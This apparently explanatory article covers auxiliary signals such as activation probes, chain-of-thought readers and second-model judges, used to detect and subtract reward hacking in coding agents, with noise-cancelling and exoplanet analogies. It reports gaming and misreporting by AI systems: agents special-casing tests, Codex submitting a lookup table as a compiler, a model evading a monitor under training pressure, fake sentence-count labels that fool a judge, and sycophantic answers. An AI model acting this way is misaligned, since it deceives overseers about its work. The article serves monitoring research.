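# Auxiliary Monitoring Signals for Detecting and Removing Unwanted Behaviour in AI Systems

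## What an auxiliary monitoring signal is

An auxiliary monitoring signal is a measurement that developers record alongside an AI system's output because it tends to change when the system misbehaves. The signal is separate from the output itself, which might be an essay, a medical answer or a computer program. It can come from the numbers inside the system while it works, from the reasoning it writes down along the way, or from a second AI system that inspects the output. Developers can use the signal to flag misbehaviour, and also to estimate how much of the output is unwanted and remove that amount.

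A coding agent is an AI system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Suppose a developer asks one for a function that gives the weekday of any date, and supplies five tests, each a date with its correct weekday. The agent can program the calendar arithmetic, or it can write five lines that return the five expected answers, which programmers call special-casing. Both programs pass every test, but the special-cased one is useless for any other date. Special-casing is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way that the designer of the score did not intend.

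The output is the agent's code and its test score. The wanted part of the score comes from solving the task, and the unwanted part comes from special-casing particular inputs. A single program can do both. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 runs of a small coding agent, and in 150 of them the agent took a shortcut but also passed a set of hidden tests. In nearly all of these 150 runs, the program contained a routine that solved the problem, plus extra branches for inputs the agent had seen.

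Special-casing also occurs in much larger projects. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 pieces of systems software. The agents could see one set of tests while they worked, and the researchers held back another. In one task, OpenAI's agent Codex had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table and submitted the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-back ones. Someone who sees only the visible score cannot detect this, which is why it is useful to record another signal as well.

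### Detecting and subtracting

Detection is the simpler use of the signal. The developer turns the signal into a score and picks a threshold. When a run scores above the threshold, a person reads the code, or software halts the agent. Detection does not change the code or its test score.

Subtracting changes the number itself:

corrected score = observed score − estimated unwanted part

The compiler task illustrates this. The same search had produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines before it arrived at the lookup table. The genuine compiler passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-back ones, but the search software ranked candidates by their visible score, so it chose the table. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates, which is 97 points for the table and 10 for the genuine compiler. Subtracting the gap from the visible score leaves the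 table with 0 and the genuine compiler with 43, which reverses their order. This calculation is circular because the gap comes from the held-back tests, and anyone who has those tests can use their pass rate directly. Auxiliary signals are useful where there are no such tests, or too few, and the unwanted part of the score has to be estimated.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adjusts benchmark scores using a signal that is very easy to measure, the length of the answer. Long answers can score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, partly because they have more chances to match something in the marking scheme. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adds points for answers shorter than that. An older model, GPT-5.1, averaged 4,222 characters and had the highest raw score of the eight models compared, 64.2. The correction lowers its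 score by 13.3 points to 50.9, the lowest of the eight. Whether that is fair depends on how much of the extra length was padding. OpenAI acknowledges that a longer answer may be better when it adds valuable information, but a fixed deduction per character penalises that information as much as padding.

Subtraction therefore requires more from a signal than detection does. Detection works as long as bad runs score higher than good ones, but subtraction also requires an accurate estimate of how much to remove, because an estimate that is too large removes some honest work as well.

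### Three conditions

Both uses rest on the same three conditions.

1. The signal responds to the unwanted behaviour. This fails if the misbehaviour leaves no trace in the record; Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, warn that a model's written reasoning may omit what matters.
2. The signal does not respond to the wanted behaviour. This fails for the gap in SpecBench when a program is merely incomplete: one database had features that worked singly but not together, and it showed a gap of 65 points without any deliberate cheating.
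3. Both facts stay true as the system changes. This fails when training teaches a model to avoid the signal: Jiang and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor disliked the vocabulary of its code, and by training step 240 the monitor rated 339 of 344 shortcuts as probably clean.

Leakage is wanted behaviour that shows up in the signal. In detection, it causes false alarms. In subtraction, it causes some of what was good to be removed along with the bad, which is harder to notice because the corrected score looks as tidy as before. Stability over time is also hard to establish, because tests of a signal's responses on today's system are weak evidence of how it will respond after another round of training.

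### Language models, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The coding agent is a language model with tools that let a computer save and run some of the text it produces.

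A model turns incoming tokens into output probabilities by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These exist whether or not anyone records them. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is much easier to read than activations, but it may not match the computation behind the answer.

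Developers usually train coding agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader is a set of visible tests, special-casing those tests gets the same score as solving the task. Jiang and colleagues trained a model this way, under prompts that permitted shortcuts. On new problems, 82% to 91% of the trained model's passing solutions were cheats.

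A monitor is any procedure that turns an auxiliary signal into a score for how likely the behaviour is to be unwanted. One example is a second language model that reads the agent's code and grades its honesty. Another is a probe, a small classifier that developers train to read one property from a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. The probe has one weight for each activation in a token. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products, averages the result over all tokens, adds a constant, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a run's activations lie along it. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe needs far less extra computation than a second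 language model.

The direct evidence on whether special-casing shows up in activations comes mostly from small models. Wilhelm and colleagues took three models with seven to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one copy of each on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then fitted classifiers to tell the two copies' activations apart. They then tested the classifiers on further copies whose training data contained between 5% and 90% reward hacking. The classifiers' scores rose with that share, though they levelled off in one of the three models. This is encouraging but indirect, because the classifiers learned to identify which copy was running, not what it did on a particular occasion. Jiang and colleagues labelled individual runs of a single model by their behaviour, which comes closer to what a developer needs.

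### Measuring a monitor

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a signal and the unwanted part of a score, each run has a deviation from the average on both quantities. The correlation is the average product of these two deviations over all runs, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which measure spread. A value of 1 means the runs, plotted as points, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line trend. An ideal auxiliary signal correlates strongly with the unwanted part and not at all with the wanted part. Zero correlation does not guarantee independence, however, because two quantities can have a curved relationship and still have zero correlation.

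The basic measures of an alarm are its detection rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of good cases it flags. A lower threshold tends to raise both, so either rate means little without the other. For example, a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. One monitor built by Jiang and colleagues combines activations with features of the finished files, and it caught 99% of shortcuts at a false alarm rate of 1%.

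AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. The calculation compares every bad case with every good case. Each pair counts as 1 if the bad case scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 otherwise, and the AUROC is the average. If two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

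A monitor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. A monitor that scores below 0.5 ranks cases backwards. This happened to the vocabulary monitor that served as a training penalty, whose AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.14. For their main results, Jiang and colleagues compare only runs on the same programming problem, so a monitor cannot score well just by recognising problems where shortcuts are likely. On this stricter measure, their best probe using only activations scored 0.987, and the combined monitor scored 0.997.

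AUROC and the two rates do not account for the base rate, which is how common the unwanted behaviour is. About a fifth of the test runs in HACKTRACE contained shortcuts, because the prompts invited them. Under a neutral prompt, the figure was 0.9%. If the combined monitor caught 99% of bad runs and flagged 1% of good runs in both settings, about 96 of every 100 alarms would be real when a fifth of the runs were bad. At 0.9%, 10,000 runs would include 90 bad runs and 9,910 good ones. The monitor would catch 89 of the bad runs but also flag 99 good ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Some unwanted behaviour is far rarer. OpenAI estimated before release that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its largest GPT-5.6 model would break its policy on harassment.

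### Origins

The idea of recording a second signal to clean up a first is older than language models. In 1971 John Kaunitz, who worked with Bernard Widrow at Stanford, used a second microphone near a source of noise to remove that noise from a recording of speech. The standard account is the 1975 paper "Adaptive Noise Cancelling: Principles and Applications". In 2016 Paul Christiano wrote a note on learning from auxiliary signals when true labels, meaning trustworthy judgements of individual cases, are hard to obtain. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) quotes him as saying that a good evaluation could take several hours for a decision that a machine made in one second. By 2026 probes were in use on deployed language models. Kramár and colleagues report their use in Google's Gemini, and OpenAI serves two of its GPT-5.6 models with classifiers that read activations and can stop an answer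 midway. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a system with probes on live traffic and report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that it flagged 0.05%. General-purpose tools followed, such as *Undercurrent* (2026), which runs a developer's own probes inside the software that serves a model to many users at once. The probes at Google and Anthropic look mainly for people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons, so their results in deployment are little evidence of how well a probe would catch a coding agent that special-cases its tests.

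## How a reference signal is used to subtract noise

The adaptive noise canceller, described in the 1975 paper by Widrow and colleagues, uses two sensors to estimate the noise to be subtracted. In an aircraft, for example, a primary microphone near the pilot's mouth picks up speech and engine noise, while a reference microphone beside the engine picks up only the noise. The speech is the wanted part of the primary recording, the engine noise is the unwanted part, and the reference recording is the auxiliary signal.

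The noise reaches the two microphones at different strengths and with different echoes, so the canceller has to multiply the reference by a weight before subtracting it from the other recording. The right weight is hard to find because nobody has a recording of the speech alone or knows how the noise travels through the cabin.

### Minimising the output power

Let s be the speech, n the noise in the primary recording, r the reference and w the weight. At each moment,

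output = s + n − w·r

All of these quantities swing above and below zero, as sound pressure does, and average out to zero. The power of a quantity is the average of its square. Squaring the output and averaging gives three terms:

output power = average of s² + average of (n − w·r)² + 2 × average of s·(n − w·r)

The pilot's speech is unrelated to the engine noise, so the product in the last term is positive about as often as it is negative and averages to zero. The first term is the power of the speech, which does not depend on the weight w. Changing w therefore changes only the middle term, the power of the noise left after subtraction. The weight that gives the lowest output power also gives the lowest leftover noise, and it leaves the speech s unchanged. This is useful because we can measure the output power but cannot measure the leftover noise directly.

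The best weight follows from the same expression. As a function of w, the output power is a parabola:

output power = var(primary) − 2w·cov(primary, reference) + w²·var(reference)

Here var is the variance, which equals the power for a quantity that averages zero, and cov is the covariance, the average product of two such quantities. The parabola is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

best w = cov(primary, reference) / var(reference)

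Suppose the noise in the primary recording has power 4 and the reference is the same noise at half the amplitude. The reference then has power 1 and its covariance with the primary is 2, so the best weight is 2 / 1 = 2. Doubling the reference and subtracting it removes all of the noise. The formula for the weight is the same as for the slope of a regression line, because the canceller predicts the primary recording from the reference and keeps the remainder.

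A single weight can correct for loudness but not for delays or echoes, so practical cancellers store the most recent samples of the reference, often a few dozen, and give each one its own weight. The argument about output power still applies with multiple weights.

### Learning the weight one sample at a time

The formula for the best weight needs averages over a long recording, and the right weight may change when someone moves a microphone. The least mean squares algorithm, or LMS, avoids both problems by correcting the weight a little after every sample. Widrow, Duvall and colleagues (1982), in *Signal Cancellation Phenomena in Adaptive Antennas*, write the update as

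new w = old w + 2μ × output × reference

where μ is a small positive constant that sets the size of the step. The rule comes from the slope of the squared output. When w increases slightly, the squared output changes at a rate of −2 × output × reference, so a step in the opposite direction makes it smaller.

Suppose the best weight is 2, the current weight is 1.5 and μ is 0.05. When the reference reads 1 and the speech is 0.3, the primary microphone reads 0.3 + 2 = 2.3. The output is 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8, and the weight rises by 2 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, to 1.58. If the reference next reads −1 while the speech is still 0.3, the primary microphone reads 0.3 − 2 = −1.7 and the output is −1.7 + 1.58 = −0.12. The weight then rises by only 0.012, to 1.592.

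The two steps differ because the speech pushed the weight up by 0.03 in the first and down by 0.03 in the second, while the leftover noise pushed it up both times. Over many samples, the pushes from the speech cancel out and those from the noise add up until the weight is close to 2. A larger μ brings the weight there sooner but also makes it fluctuate more in response to the speech.

### An imperfect reference

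A reference can be free of speech and still be a poor copy of the noise, for instance because the microphone adds a hiss of its own. Let ρ be the correlation between the reference and the noise in the primary recording. At the best weight, the leftover noise power is

var(n) − cov(n, r)² / var(r) = (1 − ρ²) × var(n)

because ρ² is by definition cov(n, r)² divided by var(n)·var(r). A correlation of 0.9 sounds high, but it leaves 19% of the noise power in the output, which is 44% of the amplitude. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the power and 87% of the amplitude. Removing 99% of the noise power takes a correlation of about 0.995.

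A reference with ρ = 0.5 is still somewhat useful for an alarm, because high readings tend to accompany high noise, but subtracting it removes little of the noise. The subtraction leaves the wanted part, s, intact because the reference contains none of it.

### What leakage does

Now suppose that the reference microphone also picks up some of the pilot's voice:

r = a·n + b·s

The number b measures the leakage. With S for the power of the speech and N for the power of the noise, and with speech and noise still unrelated, the formula for the best weight gives

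w = (a·N + b·S) / (a²·N + b²·S)

The output contains the speech multiplied by 1 − w·b and the noise multiplied by 1 − w·a. Putting in the value of w turns these into

share of speech amplitude kept = a·N·(a − b) / (a²·N + b²·S)

share of noise amplitude kept = b·S·(b − a) / (a²·N + b²·S)

The signal-to-noise ratio is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. In the reference, this ratio is b²·S / (a²·N). In the output, most of the factors cancel, leaving a²·N / (b²·S), which is the reciprocal of the reference's ratio. The output is therefore cleaner when the reference contains less speech.

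The ratio does not measure how much of the speech survives. The table gives the results for speech power 1, noise power 4 and a = 1, so the primary recording starts with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25.

| Leakage b | Ratio in the reference | Ratio in the output | Speech amplitude kept | Output power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no noise left | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 400 | 90% | 0.81 |
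| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 16 | 47% | 0.24 |

At b = 0.5, the signal-to-noise ratio is still 64 times better than in the original recording and a listener would hear clean speech, but the speech has lost more than half its amplitude. Output power does not reveal this loss. The canceller works by minimising output power, which falls further as more speech leaks into the reference, because the canceller then removes speech along with noise. Detecting the leak requires a separate test of the reference, such as injecting artificial signals, as physicists do with gravitational-wave detectors.

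The loss matters more in some uses than in others. In this example every part of the speech shrinks by the same factor, so the listener can turn up the volume. A canceller with many weights can remove some frequencies more than others, which distorts the speech. If the wanted quantity is a test score, its size matters, and someone who does not know b cannot tell whether a system with a corrected score of 47 earned 47 points or earned 100 and lost 53 in the correction.

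### Cancellers that remove the wanted signal

A canceller can also destroy the wanted signal even when the reference contains none of it. The derivation assumed that s and r are unrelated, so that their product averages to zero, but the average is close to zero only over a long enough time. For example, two tones of slightly different pitch stay nearly in step for a while before they drift apart. A canceller that adapts within that time subtracts the wanted tone as if it were a copy of the reference.

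Widrow and colleagues showed in 1982 that when the reference is a pure tone, the canceller acts as a notch filter, deleting a narrow band of frequencies around the tone from the primary channel. The width of the band is proportional to how fast the weights adapt. In a simulation, the measured width was within 2% of the prediction. The notch also appeared when the primary input was random noise uncorrelated with the reference. The weights in these runs never settled. They kept oscillating at the difference between the reference frequency and a nearby wanted frequency, which turned the reference tone into a copy of the wanted signal at that frequency, and the canceller then subtracted it.

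The practical concern in that work was jamming. An adaptive antenna combines the outputs of several receiving elements, with weights that minimise the total output power. One version, the Frost beamformer, is also constrained to pass signals from one chosen direction at full strength, which is meant to protect the wanted signal. This protection fails if the signal is a pure tone and a jammer sends a much stronger tone of the same frequency from another direction. The beamformer then reduces its output power to zero by admitting just enough of the jammer to cancel the signal. It still satisfies the constraint, so the algorithm is working as specified.

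When the match is less exact, the loss is partial. In one simulation, the wanted signal covered a band of frequencies, the jammer was a tone in the middle of that band, and the weights adapted over about 20 samples. The output distortion had roughly a quarter of the signal's power. This damage was visible only in the output spectrum. Inspecting the weights would not have exposed it, since a similar test showed an even response towards the signal and a gain about a hundred times lower towards the jammer.

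Slower adaptation narrows the notch but delays the response when the interference changes. Kenneth Duvall addressed this by using one beamformer to learn the weights and another to produce the output. A signal from the chosen direction reaches all the elements at the same moment, so subtracting each element's signal from its neighbour's removes it and leaves a modified version of the jamming signal. The first beamformer learns its weights from these differences, and the second applies the same weights to the original inputs. In the comparison with the Frost beamformer, Duvall's version produced no visible distortion. The method requires knowing the direction of the wanted signal, and in 1982 nobody had yet established how imperfect hardware affects it.

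Learning the weights while the wanted part is absent also helps with the leaky microphone, but only partly. If the canceller learns its weight while the pilot is silent, it settles on w = 1, and with b = 0.5 the output is exactly 0.5·s. This removes the noise but also halves the speech amplitude, because the canceller subtracts the speech that leaked into the reference along with the noise.

### Extracting a fetal heartbeat

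Recovering the heartbeat of a fetus is a standard test of these methods on real data. Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen record the electrical activity of both hearts, and the mother's is much stronger. Filtering by frequency cannot separate the two signals because their frequencies overlap. In the 1970s Widrow's group used abdominal electrodes as the primary input and electrodes on the chest, far from the fetus, as references.

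Zarzoso and Nandi (2001), in *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiogram Extraction*, applied this arrangement to two recordings, the longer of which lasted ten seconds and had five abdominal and three chest channels. They computed the optimal weights from the whole recording, with 50 weights for each reference, so slow or unstable adaptation could not worsen the result. A fairly clear fetal heartbeat emerged in four of the five abdominal channels of the longer recording, with some noise and traces of the mother's heartbeat. The remaining channel kept a slow drift, which they attribute to the mother's breathing. The chest electrodes picked up hardly any of this drift, so the canceller had no reference for subtracting it, and ρ in the residual formula was close to zero for that part of the noise.

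The number of references also matters. A heart's electrical activity has a direction that changes during each beat, and a pair of electrodes records only the component along one line. *Systematic analysis of single- and multi-reference adaptive filters for non-invasive fetal electrocardiography* (Sulas, Urru and colleagues, 2020) compared a canceller that used one pair of chest electrodes with one that used three pairs pointing in different directions. It used 28 ten-second recordings, each with four abdominal channels, from 20 women between the 21st and 27th weeks of pregnancy. A simultaneous ultrasound trace of blood flow showed when the fetal heart was beating.

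With one reference, the canceller reduced the amplitude of the mother's heartbeat by a median factor of about 4 to 6, depending on the channel. With three, the median factor was about 19 to 57. The median accuracy of an automatic detector of fetal beats was between 0.61 and 0.70 with one reference and between 0.85 and 0.92 with three. A single reference did poorly even on the abdominal channel parallel to it, where one might expect it to be enough. Median accuracy on that channel was 0.62 with one reference and 0.85 with three.

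Leakage does not seem to have removed much of the fetal signal. With three references, the median amplitude of the fetal beats was 4% to 13% lower after cancellation than before. Sulas and colleagues attribute the drop to the filter's frequency response and to the mother's heartbeat, which inflates the amplitude estimates in the raw recordings. They consider the chest electrodes too far from the fetus to pick up its heartbeat. That is plausible, though undetected leakage would also lower the amplitude.

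When Sulas and colleagues repeated the comparison on 400 simulated channels, the difference in detection accuracy nearly disappeared. Median accuracy was 0.90 to 0.93 with one reference and 0.92 to 0.96 with three, although three references still removed more of the mother's signal. The simulated fetal beats were so easy to detect that even a poor canceller was good enough. A developer who had tested only on simulated data would have concluded that the two extra references were not worth adding.

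### Separating signals without a clean reference

Sometimes every sensor records a mixture, so no clean reference exists. Blind source separation treats all the recordings alike and looks for combinations of them that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another.

The leaky microphone with a = 1 and b = 0.5 shows why this can succeed where the canceller fails. The two recordings are s + n and n + 0.5·s, and two simple combinations pull them apart:

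primary − reference = 0.5·s

reference − 0.5 × primary = 0.5·n

The canceller does not find the first of these, because its weight of 1.06 gives a lower output power than a weight of 1. Minimizing output power always makes the output uncorrelated with the reference, but the two are not independent here because both still contain speech and noise. Blind separation looks for outputs that are also independent, which requires more information than correlations provide.

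Zarzoso and Nandi used a two-stage method. It first combines the recordings into new signals that are uncorrelated and have equal power. Infinitely many sets meet this condition, since rotating one set produces another. The method then rotates the signals pair by pair, using averages of fourth-order products, until they are as close to independent as it can make them.

This replaces the assumption of a clean reference with several others. The sources must be independent, which is reasonable for the hearts of a mother and a fetus. Each sensor must record a fixed weighted sum of the sources without delays, which is a good approximation for electrical signals in the body but not for sound in a cabin with echoes. The basic version needs at least as many sensors as sources. At most one source may follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), because rotating a set of independent Gaussian signals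 of equal power leaves their statistics unchanged, so the second stage cannot separate them.

On the longer recording, Zarzoso and Nandi obtained eight sources from the eight electrodes. They inspected the waveforms and assigned three sources to the mother's heart, two to the fetal heart and three to interference. One of the interference sources was the slow drift that the canceller could not remove, and leaving it out of the reconstruction cleaned up the affected channel. They judged the fetal heartbeats recovered this way to be clearly better than the canceller's on both recordings. A run with only three abdominal electrodes and no chest electrodes also produced a usable fetal signal.

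The evidence is thin, however, because it consists of two short recordings compared by eye, with no numerical score. Sulas and colleagues accept that blind separation performs better on this problem, but they say it needs more than eight channels in total, which is a drawback for a wearable monitor. Blind separation also returns unlabelled sources in no particular order and at no particular scale, so a person or another program has to decide which ones to keep. Zarzoso and Nandi consider how the recovered sources correspond to physical ones the most important open question, because one heart can appear as two or three sources.

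### Half-sibling regression

The canceller's weights can only rescale and add up samples of the reference. Schölkopf, Hogg and colleagues (2015), in *Removing systematic errors for exoplanet search via latent causes*, describe a general version that allows any kind of prediction, and they prove when it works. They call it half-sibling regression. The observed quantity Y is the sum of a wanted part Q and some unknown function f of a noise source N:

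Y = Q + f(N)

The reference X is another set of measurements that the same noise source affects. X and Y are like half-siblings, since they have one parent, N, in common, while Q is a parent of Y alone. The estimate of the wanted part is

estimate of Q = Y − E[Y | X]

where E[Y | X] is the average value of Y among cases with the same X, in other words the best prediction of Y from the reference. In practice, an ordinary regression program estimates it from data.

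The central condition is that Q is independent of X. A reference that contains no information about Q cannot help to predict it, so the best prediction of Q from X is simply its overall average, E[Q]. This gives

E[Y | X] = E[Q] + E[f(N) | X]

and subtracting it from Y leaves

estimate of Q = (Q − E[Q]) + (f(N) − E[f(N) | X])

The first bracket is the wanted part measured from its own average. The second is the noise that the reference failed to predict. Its average square is the expected error:

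expected squared error = E[Var(f(N) | X)]

which is how much the noise still varies, on average, once X is fixed. If the reference determines the noise completely, the error is zero. When noise and reference are jointly Gaussian, the expression reduces to the canceller's residual, a share 1 − ρ² of the noise power.

Even with a perfect reference, the method recovers only how Q varies around its average, not the average itself. An astronomer looking for brief dips in a star's brightness doesn't need the average. If Q is the honest part of a test score, the method can show which runs were better than others, but the average level of honest performance has to be estimated another way.

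Schölkopf and colleagues also prove that many imperfect references can replace a perfect one. Suppose each reference is the noise plus an independent disturbance with the same power as the noise. Using one reference leaves half of the noise power in the output. Averaging nine cuts the disturbance's power to a ninth and leaves a tenth of the noise power. This works only if the disturbances are independent, because an error common to all the references does not average out.

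The main application was NASA's Kepler space telescope, which monitored 150,000 stars for planets. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly, and for a planet like Earth the dip is less than one part in ten thousand and lasts less than half a day. When the telescope moves by about a hundredth of a pixel, the measured brightness changes by a similar amount or more. But these movements affect many stars at once, and nothing else would make two stars light years apart brighten and fade together.

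The researchers predicted each pixel of a target star from 4,000 pixels belonging to about 150 other stars of similar brightness. All of these were on the same imaging chip as the target, where the errors are most alike, but at least 20 pixels away so that none of its stray light could reach them. The fit used one month of data at a time, or about 1,300 measurements. With more weights than measurements, a regression can reproduce almost any curve, including the dip from a planet. To prevent this, the researchers penalised large weights and tuned the penalty on data left out of the fit.

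On 1,000 stars, the corrected curves were less noisy overall than those from Kepler's own highly tuned software. That comparison is not conclusive on its own, since removing wanted signal also makes a curve quieter. The corrected curves of three example stars with known planets are stronger evidence, because the dips survived while much of the other variation disappeared.

Schölkopf and colleagues report some leakage. The method removed part of the stars' natural variation because, over a limited period, some of the 150 stars happen to vary in a similar rhythm to the target. They accepted this because they were looking for planets and regarded natural variation as noise. They removed more of it by adding the target's own past and future brightness to the predictors, leaving out everything within nine hours of the moment they were correcting to protect the dips. An astronomer studying the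 stars themselves would have lost part of the data.

The method proved useful after 2013, when a mechanical failure made Kepler harder to point and its errors grew. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) reports that the group's work on this later data included the first detection of the planet now called K2-18b, and that astronomers later found traces of water in the planet's atmosphere.

Other fields have since adopted the approach, and their reasons for assuming independence vary in strength. *The unpopular Package* (2021) applies it to TESS, a later space telescope, and again relies on distance, requiring the target and reference pixels to be several times further apart than the light of one star spreads. For direct images of planets, *Half-sibling regression meets exoplanet imaging* (2022) argues that telescope errors can hardly depend on whether a given pixel contains a planet.

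The case for subtraction is weaker in genomics. *Towards personalized epigenomics* uses half-sibling regression to clean up measurements of histone modifications, which are chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. The reference is a background signal that partly reflects how open the packaging is, and the paper assumes, as a simplification, that the true marks are independent of this background. Some of the marks are associated with open packaging, so the subtraction may remove part of the real signal. Subtraction inside a language model is more like this example than the Kepler one, because a single network computes both the reference and the behaviour that developers want to keep.

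## Choosing which signal to read

Developers who monitor a coding agent have to choose among imperfect signals. The main candidates are the agent's activations, its chain of thought, its own report on its conduct, a second model's verdict on its output, and records from the computer it works on, such as test logs.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main cost | Who produces it | Can the agent alter it? |
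|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Properties of the run that no text mentions | Labelled examples for a probe, and access to the model's internals | The agent's own network | Not by editing them, though training can change them |
| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons | A person or a model has to read it | The agent | Yes, by writing something else |
| Second model's verdict | Faults visible in the code and commands | The second model has to process the whole run | A separate model | Only through the text that the second model reads |
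| Self-report | Violations that the agent can identify | Extra text after each run, and usually extra training | The agent | Yes |
| Environment records | Which commands ran, which files changed, which tests passed | Storage, and work to protect the records | The operating system and the test software | Yes, if it has permission to write to them |

Suppose the agent special-cases the weekday function for its five tests. The test log shows five passes, as it would for an honest solution. (If the agent had edited the tests instead, a log of file changes would show it.) A second model can detect the five branches in the code. The chain of thought may contain the decision to copy the expected answers, and the agent may mention it in a self-report. A probe may give a high score even when none of the text mentions the shortcut.

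### Reading what the agent writes

A second language model needs no access to the agent's activations, so a developer can use one even when another company runs the agent. Its weakness is that the agent writes much of what the second model reads. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker model that was bad at counting judged the results. During training, the writing model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their true length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures.

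The chain of thought can contain information that the output leaves out. In the letter task, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard to ensure and that it should approximate, but the letter presented the counts as exact. Reading the reasoning can also reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. This signal is available only as long as models reason in readable text, and rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads can make the reasoning less informative.

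Text monitors also get worse as the text gets longer. Martin and Roger report this in *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), and *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a known problem for language models used as monitors. This matters particularly for coding agents, because a single run can include whole files, error messages and repeated test results, while the special-cased branches take up only a few lines. A detection rate measured on short transcripts may therefore be too optimistic for long ones. Splitting the run keeps each text short, but the monitor may then see the expected answers in one piece and the branches that return them in another.

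### What activations add

Activations are attractive because a model can compute things it does not write down. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed models' answers while they were still writing them. In all 19 models, the model assigned a lower probability to the text after the change, so the change had affected the computation. Yet almost none of the models could report what had happened. When a model did mention something odd, it attributed the oddity to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

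A monitor may not need the activations from the original run. A developer who has saved the transcript can feed it through the same model later to compute new activations from almost the same text. In October 2026, Oldfield and colleagues published a test of how much a monitor loses by using these new activations.

The researchers gave four models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each post, each model chose one of two answers without a chain of thought, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint about which answer the user favoured. The researchers kept the runs in which the model gave the hinted answer. To distinguish flattery from agreement the model would have reached anyway, the monitor had to predict whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

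The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the model had answered. The researchers then asked the model whether its answer would have changed without the hint, and it replied yes or no with the extra weights active, using its stored computations from the conversation. In a preliminary check, the researchers either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it. Trained monitors could identify which, although nothing in the text indicated it, so this design can read information that exists only in the activations.

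The researchers then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each run. One version paraphrased the post. Another kept every word but pasted the whole conversation into a single message. The last left the conversation unchanged but added an instruction explaining that it was a transcript of an earlier run. Every monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The table gives the AUROC on held-out posts, averaged over five repetitions.

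| What the prediction used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Conversation in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin, no monitor | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The same question, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

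The original run always came first, but never by more than 0.014 over the best altered version. For the smaller Gemma model, the lead was about 0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero. The answer margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers in the original run, and a narrow margin suggests that the hint determined the answer. In some models, this margin alone did nearly as well as the trained monitors.

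So a developer who kept only transcripts can recompute most of what such a monitor uses. The experiment does not show that a separate text monitor would do equally well, because even the altered versions went through the same model. Oldfield and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that made this comparison, in which predictors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over those that used only text.

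The averages also include a group of harder cases, the 13% to 17% of test posts where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had made a difference. Every method did worse on these posts than on the rest, and the AUROC of the answer margin was up to 0.275 lower. The monitor with the original activations had the highest average on them in all four models, often by a wider gap than across all posts. If a developer mainly worries about borderline behaviour, the original activations may be more useful than the 0.014 difference suggests. The task is still much simpler than coding, since all the behaviour is in one token.

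Long coding runs cause a similar problem for probes as for text monitors. If a probe averages over all tokens, 50 tokens of special-casing that each score 4 points above normal raise the average of a 500-token run by 0.4, but that of a 50,000-token run by only 0.004. A probe for long runs has to combine token scores in some other way.

### Confessions

In the table above, asking a model about its answer gave the worst predictions in all four models. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train better self-reports. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a "confession". The model lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

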